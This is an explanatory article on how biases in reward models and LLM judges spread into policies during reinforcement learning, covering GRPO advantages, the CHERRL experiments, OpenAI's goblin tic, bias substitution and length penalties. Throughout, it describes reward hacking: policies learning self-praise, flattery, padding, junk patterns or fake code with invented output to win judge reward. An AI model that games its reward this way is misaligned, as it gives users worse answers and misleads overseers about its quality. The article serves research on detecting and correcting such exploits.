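# Reducing judge bias in reinforcement learning rewards: length controls, position swapping, ensembles and verifier gates

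## How does a judge's bias get into the model it trains?

Language models first learn to predict text, and developers then train them to give responses that people find useful or correct. Much of this later training is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, each response gets a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-reward responses more likely. The model being trained is called the policy. For an arithmetic problem or a computer program, the reward can come from a verifier, which is a rule-based check such as a match with the answer key or a set of unit tests. No such rule exists for a medical explanation or a short story, so the reward usually comes from a second model, called the judge.

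The two main kinds of judge are reward models and LLM judges. A reward model is a network that developers train on preference data, in which people have picked the better of two responses, until its scores predict those picks. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) explains the usual assumption that people prefer response a to response b with probability σ(R(a) − R(b)), where R is the true reward and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. An LLM judge is a general-purpose language model that reads the question, the response and some instructions, then prints a score. The instructions often include a rubric, a list of weighted criteria such as "names the correct dose" or "advises seeing a doctor".

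Either kind can award points for something other than quality. *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives a test for this: a judge is biased if its score shifts systematically when something irrelevant to the task changes but the quality of the response stays the same. The paper distinguishes bias from error, where the judge lacks the knowledge or reasoning to see that an answer is wrong. For example, a judge that accepts 7 as the square root of 36 has made an error, and if it scores the same answer higher once bold headings are added, it also has a bias.

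A judge's bias can change a model when the judge's score is used as a reward, rather than just to rank finished models, because the policy can learn to produce whatever the judge scores highly. To counter this, developers have tried length penalties, swapping the order of compared answers, panels of judges, stronger judges and rule-based checks. How well any of these can work depends on how the bias reaches the policy.

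### From a score to an update

The simplest use of a judge, best-of-n sampling, involves no training. The policy writes n responses to a prompt, and the system keeps the one the judge scores highest. If the judge gives extra points for some stylistic flourish, users see that flourish more often, even though the policy has not changed.

Reinforcement learning does change the policy. A common algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The policy samples a group of responses to one prompt, perhaps four or eight, and the judge scores each of them. GRPO then computes an advantage for every response:

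Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes a response more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, and a larger advantage in either direction causes a larger change. The advantage depends only on how the response's reward compares with the rewards of the other responses in its group.

Suppose a judge scores four responses to one prompt. Two have a true quality of 0.5 and two have a true quality of 0.6, but the judge adds 0.2 to the first response's score because it contains a flourish.

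| Response | True quality | Judge's bonus | Reward | Advantage if the judge were unbiased | Actual advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (flourish) | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.7 | −1 | +1.41 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | −1 | −1.41 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | +1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | +1 | 0 |

The rewards average 0.6 and their standard deviation is about 0.071, so the first response gets an advantage of +1.41. It is of below-average quality, and it is the only one that training reinforces. The two better responses get no push at all. (The exact figure depends on how one computes the standard deviation, a choice that *OR Else* (2026) mentions among the things that affect the estimate. Dividing by three instead of four gives ±1.22, with the same ordering.)

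A bias affects the policy only when responses in the same group differ in the feature. If the judge had added 0.2 to all four scores, the mean would have risen by 0.2 and the advantages would have stayed the same. But because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, even a small bias can produce a large advantage. Suppose four responses are equally good and the judge adds 0.01 to the score of one of them. That response gets an advantage of about +1.73, more than in the table, because the bonus is the only difference between the scores. Some variants of GRPO drop the division, partly for reasons like this.

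### Noise averages out and bias adds up

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write the judge's score as a sum:

score = true quality + bias + noise

Noise is random variation in a judge's scores that is unrelated to the response, so the same judge might give a text 0.58 on one reading and 0.63 on the next. Bias shifts the score in the same direction whenever a particular feature appears. Whether that feature becomes more common during training depends on the average difference in reward between responses that have it and responses that lack it, and noise averages out over many responses. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2 and the bias is 0.02. In a single group of four responses, the noise is much larger than the bias. Over 10,000 responses with the feature, the average noise is typically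 about 0.2/√10,000, or 0.002, while the bias is still 0.02.

The effect of the bias also compounds during training. In the simplest model, a single parameter sets the share p of responses with the feature, and the average update to that parameter is proportional to p(1 − p) times the bias. A rare feature therefore spreads slowly at first, because few groups of responses contain it. The updates grow as the feature becomes more common, until half of the responses have it. They shrink again as the feature becomes nearly universal, because few groups then contain a response without it. By then the policy produces the feature routinely, and this change in behaviour is the transmitted bias.

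*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) compares the effects of adding random and systematic errors to a correct verifier, using sums with known answers, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. When rewards were flipped at random, the model took longer to learn but reached a similar level. The systematic errors gave full reward to any response containing a chosen word. With "Certainly", the model put the word at the front of otherwise mostly sound working, and its accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. With "python", it began to write Python-like code and invent the output, and accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under the correct verifier. The results differed because the model could add "Certainly" and still do the sum, whereas writing fake code was incompatible with doing it.

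Random errors in the reward can still harm training. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards, cites an experiment in which one model's score on a mathematics test rose from 4.8% to 72.0% with the rewards flipped on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. A different model in the same experiment collapsed at 30%. Overall, Gupta and Joshi argue that random errors mostly slow learning and that the dangerous errors are those a policy can learn to trigger.

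A grader's error can be perfectly repeatable and still have almost no effect on new prompts if the policy can find no pattern in it. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, showed this in a set of 814 training runs that taught models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer trivia questions or say "I don't know". One of their graders accepted a wrong answer whenever a scrambling function of the question and answer gave a value in a fixed 35% of its range. The policy memorised individual rewarded answers, so after training the grader accepted 83–85% of its wrong answers on the training questions but only 35–36% on new questions, which is the rate expected by chance.

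A grader's errors carried over to the model when they followed a pattern. A grader that rewarded long answers made answers to new questions longer in all eight runs. Among 750 training questions, the grading of twelve correct answers about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia, was enough to shift the whole category. Yue and Vance changed the grader from accepting all twelve to rejecting all twelve and kept everything else the same. This raised the share of unseen former-state capitals on which Llama-3.1-8B said "I don't know" from 5% to 90%, although it had known these capitals before training. The policy can also become more extreme than its judge. With the strictest judges, Llama declined to answer most of the former-state questions even where the judge would have accepted its answer.

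### Biases the policy can reach

Some biases depend on what the policy writes. It can make a response longer, add headings or bullet points, or end by praising its own work. Zhou and colleagues sort twelve biases into four groups, and most of the twelve depend on the response itself, including its length, citations to authorities, attractive formatting, confident tone and flattery. Other biases depend on how the judge's prompt presents the answers. When a judge compares two answers, it may favour whichever appears first, or one that a note in the prompt describes as the majority's choice.

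The policy cannot control whether its response appears first. If the order is random, a judge's preference for the first answer helps a good response as often as a bad one, so position bias mainly makes the reward noisier. By contrast, the policy can learn to exploit a bias towards length or self-praise. A bias that does much harm in a ranking of models may therefore do comparatively little in training, and vice versa.

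Training reinforces only what the policy actually samples, so a judge's bias toward a feature affects the model only if the policy produces that feature during training. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied real judges that accept junk such as a lone bracket or the words "Thought process:" as a correct answer. They defined the exposure of each junk pattern as how often the starting policy produces it multiplied by how often the judge accepts it. Their unmodified policy almost never produced any of these patterns (19 cases in 174,760 responses), and in control runs it exploited none of them within 300 steps. They then planted the patterns at low rates before training. In the 12 main runs where exploitation followed, the pattern that took hold first was always the one with the highest exposure. It was also the one the judge accepted most often in only 6 of those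 runs, so testing the judge alone would not have reliably predicted which pattern the policy would exploit first.

### CHERRL: known biases in a judge

With an ordinary judge, nobody can observe true quality directly, and several biases act at once, so it is hard to tell which one a policy is exploiting or when it began. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by adding a known bias themselves. Their test environment, CHERRL, uses two LLM judges. One scores the response against a rubric, and the other outputs 1 if the response contains a single chosen feature and 0 if not. The reward is the rubric score plus 0.5 times the second judge's output. Exploitation is a gain in the judge's score without a matching gain in quality. Because CHERRL records the two parts of the reward separately, the experimenters can see this happen when the bonus rises while the rubric score stalls or falls.

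Wang and colleagues used GRPO to train the policy, a small open model called Qwen3-4B. Both judges were the larger Qwen3.5-27B. They tested four biases, towards particular words, a particular format, a tone of good wishes, and self-praise, on each of two sets of prompts, VerInstruct for following instructions and HealthBench for medical questions. The policy exploited the bias in six of the eight settings. The exceptions were tone on VerInstruct and format on HealthBench. Wang and colleagues suspect that the favoured features were too rare in those settings for the policy to find them in the time available, which would fit with Lyu and colleagues' notion of exposure.

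They used two measures together to determine when exploitation began: the gap between the biased and clean rewards, and the share of top-scoring responses that show the feature. They also computed an odds ratio from the first 60 steps, before exploitation began, by dividing the odds that a successful response has the feature by the odds that an unsuccessful one has it. A ratio above 1 means the feature is more common in successful responses.

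| Prompts | Bias | Onset (step) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | tone | 68 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | particular words | 91 | 0.91 |
| HealthBench | self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct | particular words | 116 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | format | 301 | 0.86 |
| VerInstruct | self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |

Within each set of prompts, the higher the odds ratio, the earlier the onset. Wang and colleagues explain this using the sum above. If a feature is more common in good responses, the true-quality part of the score also reinforces it, so it starts spreading before the bonus has had much effect. Self-praise was more common in poor responses, so the true-quality part of the score worked against it for hundreds of steps. There were only six runs, and the pattern is weaker across the two sets of prompts (the highest ratio, 1.09, has only the third-earliest onset). Still, two complete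 orderings of three would match this pattern by chance only once in 36 tries, and the relation held when the researchers changed the weight of the bonus to 0.3 or 1.0.

If the explanation is right, the biases that a policy picks up soonest are those most correlated with real quality, so they are also the hardest to penalise without penalising good work.

How fast a habit spread after onset depended instead on how hard it was for the model to produce. In five of the six runs, the feature's share rose by at least 40% within the next 100 steps. The format bias on VerInstruct spread much more slowly. When Wang and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B directly for each feature, it produced the required format in 66% of attempts and each of the other features in at least 95%.

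Models trained with an added bias that they learned to exploit scored lower than cleanly trained models on two separate tests. On HealthBench, the untrained model scored 42.8. Training without an added bias raised this to 47.4, while training with the self-praise bias lowered it to 36.1. The word and tone biases left the model at 44.4 and 43.2, which cancelled most of the gain but kept it above its starting point. On IFBench, a test of instruction following, the untrained model scored 31.7 and clean training gave 33.3. All three exploited biases ended below both, at 27.3 for words, 27.3 for format and 23.7 for self-praise. On Arena-Hard, a general benchmark that itself uses an LLM to compare answers, the model with the self-praise habit from VerInstruct scored 10.5, slightly above the untrained 10.3 and well above the 8.5 of clean training. Wang and colleagues suspect that the evaluator there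 shares some of the same preferences, so an evaluation with the same kind of judge can miss the damage.

The onset steps may not be typical of real training, because a bonus of 0.5 is large. Wang and colleagues count a response as a success if its clean score is above 0.5. CHERRL is better evidence of the order in which biases take hold than of how soon an ordinary judge's milder biases would take hold.

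### The goblins

The same process has also occurred in production, outside an experiment. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (April 2026), the company's models had begun to mention goblins, gremlins and similar creatures in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. The "Nerdy" personality, which users could choose for the chatbot, produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin".

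OpenAI compared training outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style stood out because it gave higher scores to the outputs with these words in 76.2% of the audited datasets. Nobody had intended to reward the words, but the reward was for playfulness, and playful answers sometimes contained them.

Training used the Nerdy reward only with the Nerdy prompt, but creature words rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without that prompt. OpenAI also describes a feedback loop in which outputs with the tic went into the data for supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to imitate examples, and made the tic more likely again. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples of the tic, along with mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. GPT-5.5 launched without a Nerdy setting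 but still used the creature words more than GPT-5.4 did.

OpenAI retired the personality in March, removed the reward at fault from training and filtered the creature words out of the data. Removing the reward also removes the pressure that could otherwise shift to a similar habit, a risk known as bias substitution. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so for its coding tool Codex the company used an instruction, which suppresses the words without removing the trained tendency. *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, in The Decoder, quotes the instruction: "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons", with an exception for when the creature is relevant.

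The evidence here is weaker than in CHERRL because OpenAI compares outputs and reports trends over training, but doesn't report a matched run without the reward. Still, the reward is directly linked to the words, and the case shows that a seemingly harmless preference in a judge can spread widely before anyone traces it.

### How far it goes, and what slows it

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) is the classic measurement of what happens when policies are optimised against an imperfect judge. Human ratings were too expensive, so the study used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as a gold judge, meaning a stand-in for true quality that is not used to reward the policies. The study trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold judge's preferences and then optimised policies against them. The gold score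 rose at first and later fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising.

They plotted the gold score against the distance the policy had moved from its starting point. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two models give every response the same probability and grows as they part. With d for its square root, two simple curves fitted the results:

best-of-n: gold score = d(α − β·d)

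reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β·log d)

Here α describes the early gain and β the later loss, and larger reward models had a smaller β. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/2β, and beyond that point, picking from more samples makes the chosen response worse. Gao and colleagues also point out that well-behaved independent noise would make the gold score rise more slowly than the judge's score but would never make it fall, so the fall must have a systematic cause.

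An obvious response is to keep the policy from going so far. Developers often subtract a KL penalty from the reward, as in this objective from the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026):

maximise: average reward − β · KL(policy ‖ starting model)

(This β is the strength of the penalty and is unrelated to the β in Gao and colleagues' curves.) The policy that maximises this expression gives each response its original probability times exp(reward/β), up to a common factor. If two responses are equally good but one has the flourish worth 0.2, then with β = 0.1 the odds of the flourish grow by a factor of e², about 7.4, so a flourish that began in 1% of responses ends up in about 7%. With β = 0.02 the factor is e¹⁰, and the flourish ends up in more than 99%. A strong penalty therefore limits the bias, but it also limits gains in real quality. At β = 0.1, the odds of a response that is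 truly better by 0.1 grow by a factor of only e, about 2.7. At any penalty strength, the flourish adds twice as much to the log-odds as that improvement does, because the judge gives it twice as much reward.

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) states that the penalty limits the damage, "but it does not repair the proxy itself". Gao and colleagues found much the same by experiment. In their runs, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, whatever the penalty, so the penalty worked like early stopping, though they warn that this result may be sensitive to their settings. It is hard to know when to stop, because the judge's score keeps rising after the gold score peaks and the CHERRL onsets range from step 68 to step 478. Stopping early enough to avoid the tone bias would throw away most of a run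 in which self-praise was the only threat.

A KL penalty can still help a great deal. Ackermann and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on school mathematics problems, using a small LLM judge that could see the correct answer. Without the penalty, accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9%. In a similar run, a smaller policy filled its responses with brackets and made-up HTML tags that raised the judge's score. With the penalty, accuracy reached 55.5%, though a rule-based reward on the same problems gave about 72% with or without it. Several recent training recipes have dropped the penalty because it slows learning, which is reasonable with a reliable verifier but riskier with a judge.

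A penalty also can't be relied on to prevent a bias that needs only a small change in behaviour. Yue and Vance used one throughout their main experiments, and without it, 22–94% of the policy's answers to new questions changed. Even with the penalty, training with a strict judge still led Llama to answer "I don't know" to 98% of the questions about former-state capitals that it could answer before.

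## How can one tell whether a bias was removed, delayed or moved?

A KL penalty holds back every change in the policy, good or bad. Other countermeasures are more selective and change the reward so that one particular bias earns less. Suppose a judge overrates long answers, so a developer subtracts points for length, and the retrained policy writes shorter answers than before. At least four different things could have happened:

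- The correction removed the bias. The policy no longer pads its answers, and their quality has risen.
- The correction delayed the bias. The padding will come back if training continues or the developer weakens the KL penalty.
- The correction moved the bias. The policy pads less but does more of something else that the judge overrates, such as sounding certain. This is bias substitution.
- The correction went too far. Longer answers were partly better answers, so quality has fallen even though no other bias has grown. This is overcorrection.

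The drop in average length looks the same in all four cases.

### Delay

To detect a delay, one has to vary the amount of optimisation. Take the flourish from the previous section, which starts out in 1% of responses and earns an undeserved 0.2 points. Suppose a correction cuts that bonus to 0.1. The share of responses that contain the flourish after training then depends on the strength of the KL penalty, β:

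| β | Original bonus (0.2) | Reduced bonus (0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7% | 3% |
| 0.02 | over 99% | 60% |
| 0.01 | over 99% | over 99% |

The correction seems to have almost eliminated the flourish under the strongest penalty, but it makes no visible difference under the weakest. Halving the bonus has the same effect on the flourish as doubling β, so a partial correction only changes how much optimisation it takes to produce the flourish.

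A short run can mislead in the same way. In CHERRL, the policies had not begun to exploit the self-praise bias by step 300, so there would have been almost nothing to correct in a 300-step test of a correction for it.

Quality also has to be measured at several stages of training, because it rises and then falls as optimisation continues. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that the turning point must depend on how many human comparisons were used to train the reward model. After the same amount of training, a policy trained on one judge may still be improving while a policy trained on another is already getting worse, so a comparison of the two at that moment could reverse later.

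*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested a length correction on policies trained directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's comparisons with human-written answers as a stand-in for quality. The correction changed the win rate that a policy could reach at a given KL distance, but it did not prevent the win rate from declining with further optimisation, and may have made the decline worse.

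### How a bias moves

A longer training run will not reveal a moved bias if nobody measures the feature it moved to. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two sets of responses. The audit distribution is the fixed set on which people test a judge or a correction, such as a benchmark of ranked answer pairs. The policy-induced distribution is what the policy writes after it has been optimised against the judge. Developers usually fit a correction to the audit distribution, but its effects appear in the policy-induced distribution.

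The standard correction in their framework starts with a regression. On the audit set, one finds the weights that best predict the judge's score from a list of features:

judge's score ≈ g₁ · length + g₂ · confidence + … + remainder

One then subtracts the estimated contribution of the unwanted feature:

corrected score = judge's score − g₁ · length

On the audit set, the corrected score has a weight of exactly zero on length and unchanged weights on the other features. Repeating the regression on that set will therefore always show no length bias, whatever happens in training.

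The estimate also depends on which responses the audit set contains. Lamparth and colleagues simulated a judge whose score has a curved relation to length. They estimated a length weight of +1.0 from an audit set of average-length responses, but −1.4 from a set of much shorter ones. With the negative weight, the correction added points for length.

An example with two features, length and expressed confidence, shows how a bias can move. Suppose a judge gives one point for each standard deviation of length, of expressed confidence and of true quality. Only the points for quality are deserved. In the starting model's responses, length has a correlation of −0.5 with confidence, because longer answers contain more hedging, and 0.3 with quality, because longer answers are slightly better. Confidence and quality are uncorrelated.

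If the features are normally distributed and β is 1, the averages after training follow a simple rule. Each feature rises by its own reward weight, plus the weight of every other feature times the correlation between the two. Removing the reward for length has these effects, in standard deviations from the starting model:

| Feature | Original judge | Corrected judge |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 1 − 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8 | −0.5 + 0.3 = −0.2 |
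| Confidence | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Quality | 1 + 0.3 = 1.3 | 1.0 |

The judge rewards confidence exactly as much as before, yet the rise in confidence has doubled. The reward for length had been encouraging hedging, which partly cancelled the reward for confidence, and the correction took that counterweight away. Quality is lower because the reward for length had also been favouring somewhat better answers. In general, if a is the judge's weight on length, ρ is the correlation of length with confidence and σ is its correlation with quality, then:

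change in confidence = −ρ · a / β

change in quality = −σ · a / β

A weaker KL penalty makes both changes larger. Lamparth and colleagues saw the same pattern in a real training run, where a length penalty made answers shorter but also more confident and less accurate.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes an independent case with a different correction. The researchers retrained the reward model on new preference pairs built from exploits that a policy had found during training. In each pair, the preferred response showed none of these exploits and scored in the top quarter under the original reward model, while the other response showed at least one. The retrained model was about as accurate as the original on a test set, but the policy still exploited it, mostly in new ways. Two runs against the same reward model might also turn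 up different exploits, so this is better evidence that exploitation persisted than that the retraining redirected it.

### A table of outcomes

Lamparth and colleagues compare the policy trained on the original judge with the policy trained on the corrected one. They classify the result by the change in true quality and by whether any untargeted bias has shifted:

| True quality | Other biases unchanged | Another bias has shifted |
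|---|---|---|
| Rises | Removed | Improved, but with a moved bias |
| Stays the same | No effect | Moved, at no net cost |
| Falls | Overcorrected | Moved, with harm |

The top right cell is easy to mistake for a clean success because quality did improve. After that mistake, the next developer starts from a policy with a new bias that nobody has noticed.

The table is an incomplete definition of success. It compares policies at a single strength of optimisation, so it has no cell for a delayed bias. It leaves out whether the targeted bias has fallen in the policy. It also treats a fall in another bias the same as a rise, so a length correction that also reduced flattery would not qualify as a clean removal.

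An overcorrection can have two causes, and one can separate them by subtracting only a fraction c of the estimated contribution:

partly corrected score = judge's score − c · g₁ · length, with c between 0 and 1

If some value of the scaling factor c gives better quality than no correction, the full correction subtracted too much, and a milder one will help. If no value does, length contained real information about quality that rescaling the correction can't restore.

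### Why a fixed test set cannot settle the question

To show that a correction works, developers often report a score on a fixed test set, such as how often the corrected judge prefers the better of two answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no such score can reliably show whether the bias was removed, replaced by another or overcorrected, even if the test set includes the true quality of every response.

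Their proof uses four starting models with the same judge, correction and audit set. The models differ only in which features tend to occur together in their responses. Here is the same design with numbers from the example above:

| Length–confidence correlation | Length–quality correlation | Change in length | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.3 | −1 | 0 | +0.3 | Removed |
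| −0.5 | −0.3 | −1 | +0.5 | +0.3 | Improved, but with a moved bias |
| −0.5 | +0.3 | −1 | +0.5 | −0.3 | Moved, with harm |
| 0 | +0.3 | −1 | 0 | −0.3 | Overcorrected |

Accuracy, win rate, correlation with length and any other statistic computed from the audit set must be identical in all four rows, because the data are identical. Adding more examples or types of bias to the audit set doesn't help, since the larger set would still be the same for all four models. Measuring length in the trained policies would not distinguish the rows either.

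If the audit set consists of the starting model's own responses, however, one can estimate the trained policy's behaviour by weighting each response by exp(score/β). The estimate becomes unreliable when training favours responses that the starting model rarely writes, because the audit set contains few of them.

Lamparth and colleagues also prove that one can always identify the right cell of the table by measuring the change in quality and the changes in the untargeted biases on the optimised policies. This nearly restates the definitions, since those measurements define the cells. In practice, the hard parts are measuring true quality and deciding which features count as biases.

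The impossibility proof shows that audit scores can fail, but not how often they do. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment in which Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models on data with different amounts of label noise, then optimised policies against each. The reward models' accuracy on a standard benchmark had a rank correlation (where 1 is a perfect match in order) of 0.75 with the policies' performance under best-of-n, and 0.61 under a common reinforcement learning algorithm. *RewardBench 2* (2025), which introduced a widely used benchmark of this type, similarly found that its scores are a strong guide to best-of-n performance, but that a good score is necessary and "not sufficient" for good performance in reinforcement learning. One reason, given in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), is that training applies the reward model only to the current policy's outputs,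 which can differ a lot from those in a benchmark. Audit scores are therefore useful for discarding bad judges, but they are weak evidence that a correction worked.

Ranking tests also miss changes in scale. If a correction halves every score, the judge ranks all answers as before, but a KL-penalised policy behaves as though β had doubled. All the policy's biases shrink along with its real improvements, so weaker optimisation can look like bias removal. (GRPO cancels a uniform change in scale because it divides by the standard deviation.) Lamparth and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the spread of the judge's scores before and after a correction.

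### Thirty published corrections

Lamparth and colleagues went through 30 published works on reducing bias in preference-based training and asked which outcomes their evidence could support:

| Evidence | Works |
|---|---|
| Quality fell in at least one setting | 5 |
| Quality rose in the optimised policy, but without the measurements needed to rule out a moved bias | 12 |
| No measured change in the policy's quality that one can attribute to the correction | 13 |

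None of the 30 works gave enough evidence to establish that it had removed a bias. Lamparth and colleagues list measurements of an untargeted feature for only three of the twelve works with a quality gain, covering length in all three and refusals in one. None of the 30 measured how much confidence the optimised policy expressed, so none could have detected the substitution in the two-feature example.

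Some of these methods may well have worked. The survey judges the published evidence against a standard that its own authors proposed, and they also classified the evidence themselves, which sometimes required judgement. Two of the five cases of falling quality come from their own re-tests of published corrections. In another, they count a fall in win rate as statistically significant although the original paper reports it as not significant. The five also include one of their own methods, developed by Fein, Lamparth and others, which lowered quality with one of five reward models and raised it with the other four.

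### What a convincing test contains

1. The researchers optimise a policy against both the original and the corrected judge, from the same starting model. Best-of-n is a cheap way to begin, but reinforcement learning is the better test of a correction meant for training. Because the outcome can depend on the starting model, they repeat the comparison with a model from a different family.

2. They measure the results at several amounts of optimisation and continue well past the point where the uncorrected policy shows the bias. KL distance is a poor common scale for best-of-n and reinforcement learning, since Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning covers more distance for the same gain. The relation between the judge's score and the gold score was similar for both.

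3. They track features that the correction does not target. Lamparth and colleagues recommend at least length, confidence and sycophancy, which is the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Formatting and hedging are other good candidates, and automated searches for a judge's biases can add more.

4. They measure quality with an evaluator unlike the training judge. Known correct answers are best where they exist. Another LLM may share the judge's preferences, as the Arena-Hard result in CHERRL suggested, and a stronger judge can also be fooled. It helps to use more than one measure: in the length-penalty run by Lamparth and colleagues, multiple-choice accuracy held steady while accuracy on open-ended questions fell.

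Even a test with all of this can rule out bias only in the features it measures. A policy that passes checks for length, confidence and sycophancy might still have begun to invent quotations. Averages can also hide a change, for example if a policy becomes overconfident on hard questions and more hesitant on easy ones. Some features are partly useful, such as length when it reflects helpful detail. Lamparth and colleagues don't count a shift towards such a feature as substitution, so their table can omit some biases that moved.

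Researchers also have to decide how large a shift they can ignore. By default, Lamparth and colleagues ignore any shift within the margin of statistical error. A small, noisy experiment has a wider margin, so researchers can more easily conclude from it that no other bias moved. They can avoid this problem by setting the largest acceptable shift in advance and collecting enough data to detect it.

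## Do length penalties stop padding?

Length is a good first case for these tests because it is easy to measure and developers have tried many ways to control it. The most direct is to keep the judge unchanged and reduce the reward for long responses during training. These penalties usually shorten a policy's answers, but their effect on quality has varied widely. One policy scored higher on a chat benchmark with answers half as long, while another got many more trivia questions wrong than before.

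### Why judges favour long answers

A longer answer can cover more of what the reader needs, so some preference for length is justified, but reward models take that preference further. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on three datasets: human choices between long answers to questions (WebGPT), technical answers ranked by upvotes (Stack), and conversations in which a model was instructed to write better and worse replies (RLCD). The preferred answer was the longer one in 56%, 60% and 63% of pairs, a mild preference for length. But when the reward models scored several responses to the same prompt, their scores correlated with length at 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67.

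To find out why, Singhal and colleagues tracked how strongly each reward model favoured the preferred answer in every training pair. For most pairs the margin stayed near zero, so the model had learned little from them. The large margins came mostly from pairs in which the longer answer was preferred, and when a model was confidently wrong, it had usually picked the longer answer. Favouring longer answers is an easy rule to learn from data in which quality is hard to judge. In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) describe length as a confounder because the preference data do not separate it from the content people want.

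Some judges favor shorter responses rather than longer ones. When Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model for harmlessness, its scores correlated with length at about −0.3, probably because refusals are short and harmless.

LLM judges can cause padding too. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Base, to answer medical questions. In each run, a different LLM judge scored the responses against a rubric. When the judge was gpt-oss-120b, 97% of the trained model's responses hit the evaluation's limit of 1,024 tokens (roughly 4,000 characters), compared with 4% of the untrained model's.

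Length can also spread early in training, because responses to the same prompt nearly always differ in it.

### How much of the gain came from length?

Singhal and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter policies against their reward models with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that predates GRPO. To separate the effect of length from other improvements, they sorted responses from before and after training into length bins 20 tokens wide, then compared the average reward before and after training within each bin. A gain within a bin cannot come from greater length, except through differences of less than 20 tokens.

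| Dataset | Tokens before | Tokens after | Share of reward gain not due to length |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 | 230 | 2% |
| Stack | 203 | 257 | 53% |
| RLCD | 59 | 94 | 27% |

The Stack policy started close to the length limit, so it had less room to gain reward by writing more.

Another experiment replaced the reward model with a score based only on length, 1 − |length/target − 1|. A panel of LLM annotators that imitates human raters preferred the resulting policies to the starting model in 56%, 59% and 64% of comparisons. Policies trained on the real reward models beat the starting model in 58%, 58% and 63%.

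Training for length must have changed more than length, because the annotators were not simply choosing longer answers. The longest of eight responses sampled from the starting model won only 48%, 57% and 52% of the time, even though these responses were longer than the length-trained policy's on two of the three datasets. Singhal and colleagues suspect the KL penalty made the difference, because repetitive filler would take the policy far from its starting model, while adding description would not. Without the KL penalty, the length-only policies won just 53%, 58% and 51%. The extra length in these runs was therefore partly useful, which makes it harder to penalise safely.

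They tried several ways to hold length down during training. On WebGPT, three of them cut the average from 230 tokens to between 120 and 128:

- tripling the KL penalty, which lowered the win rate against the ordinary PPO policy to 45%;
- leaving long responses out of the updates (48%);
- rescaling the rewards by their running mean and standard deviation (49%).

The last two results are statistically indistinguishable from 50%, so about 100 of the 130 extra tokens contributed little that the annotators valued.

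The explicit length penalty did worst. It changed the reward to R + σ(1 − length/N), where N is about the starting length and σ is a running standard deviation of the rewards. On WebGPT and Stack, the reward then did not rise during training. On RLCD, the penalty cut the average length from 94 to 72 tokens, but the policy won only 44% of comparisons with the ordinary one. Across the training interventions, length still accounted for a similar share of the policy's reward gains, so the interventions had mostly slowed the drift toward longer answers rather than redirected training toward other improvements.

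### Five forms of penalty

Later methods differ in which responses they penalize and by how much. The table below draws on a comparison in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (Li, Lou and colleagues, 2026). In the table, R is the original reward, ℓ is the response's length, and ℓ̄ is the average length in its group.

| Form | Reward used in training |
|---|---|
| Additive | R − λ·ℓ |
| Threshold | R up to a length limit, then R minus a fixed or growing charge |
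| Group-relative | R + λ·(0.5 − (ℓ − shortest)/(longest − shortest)) |
| Correct answers only | R − λ·(length charge) if the answer is correct, otherwise R |
| Multiplicative | R / (1 + α·ℓ/ℓ̄) |

These forms of length penalty can be combined. *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026), for example, penalizes length only in successful attempts, and only for turns longer than 2,000 tokens. The penalty rises along a curve to about 0.1 at 5,000 tokens, with a maximum of 0.2.

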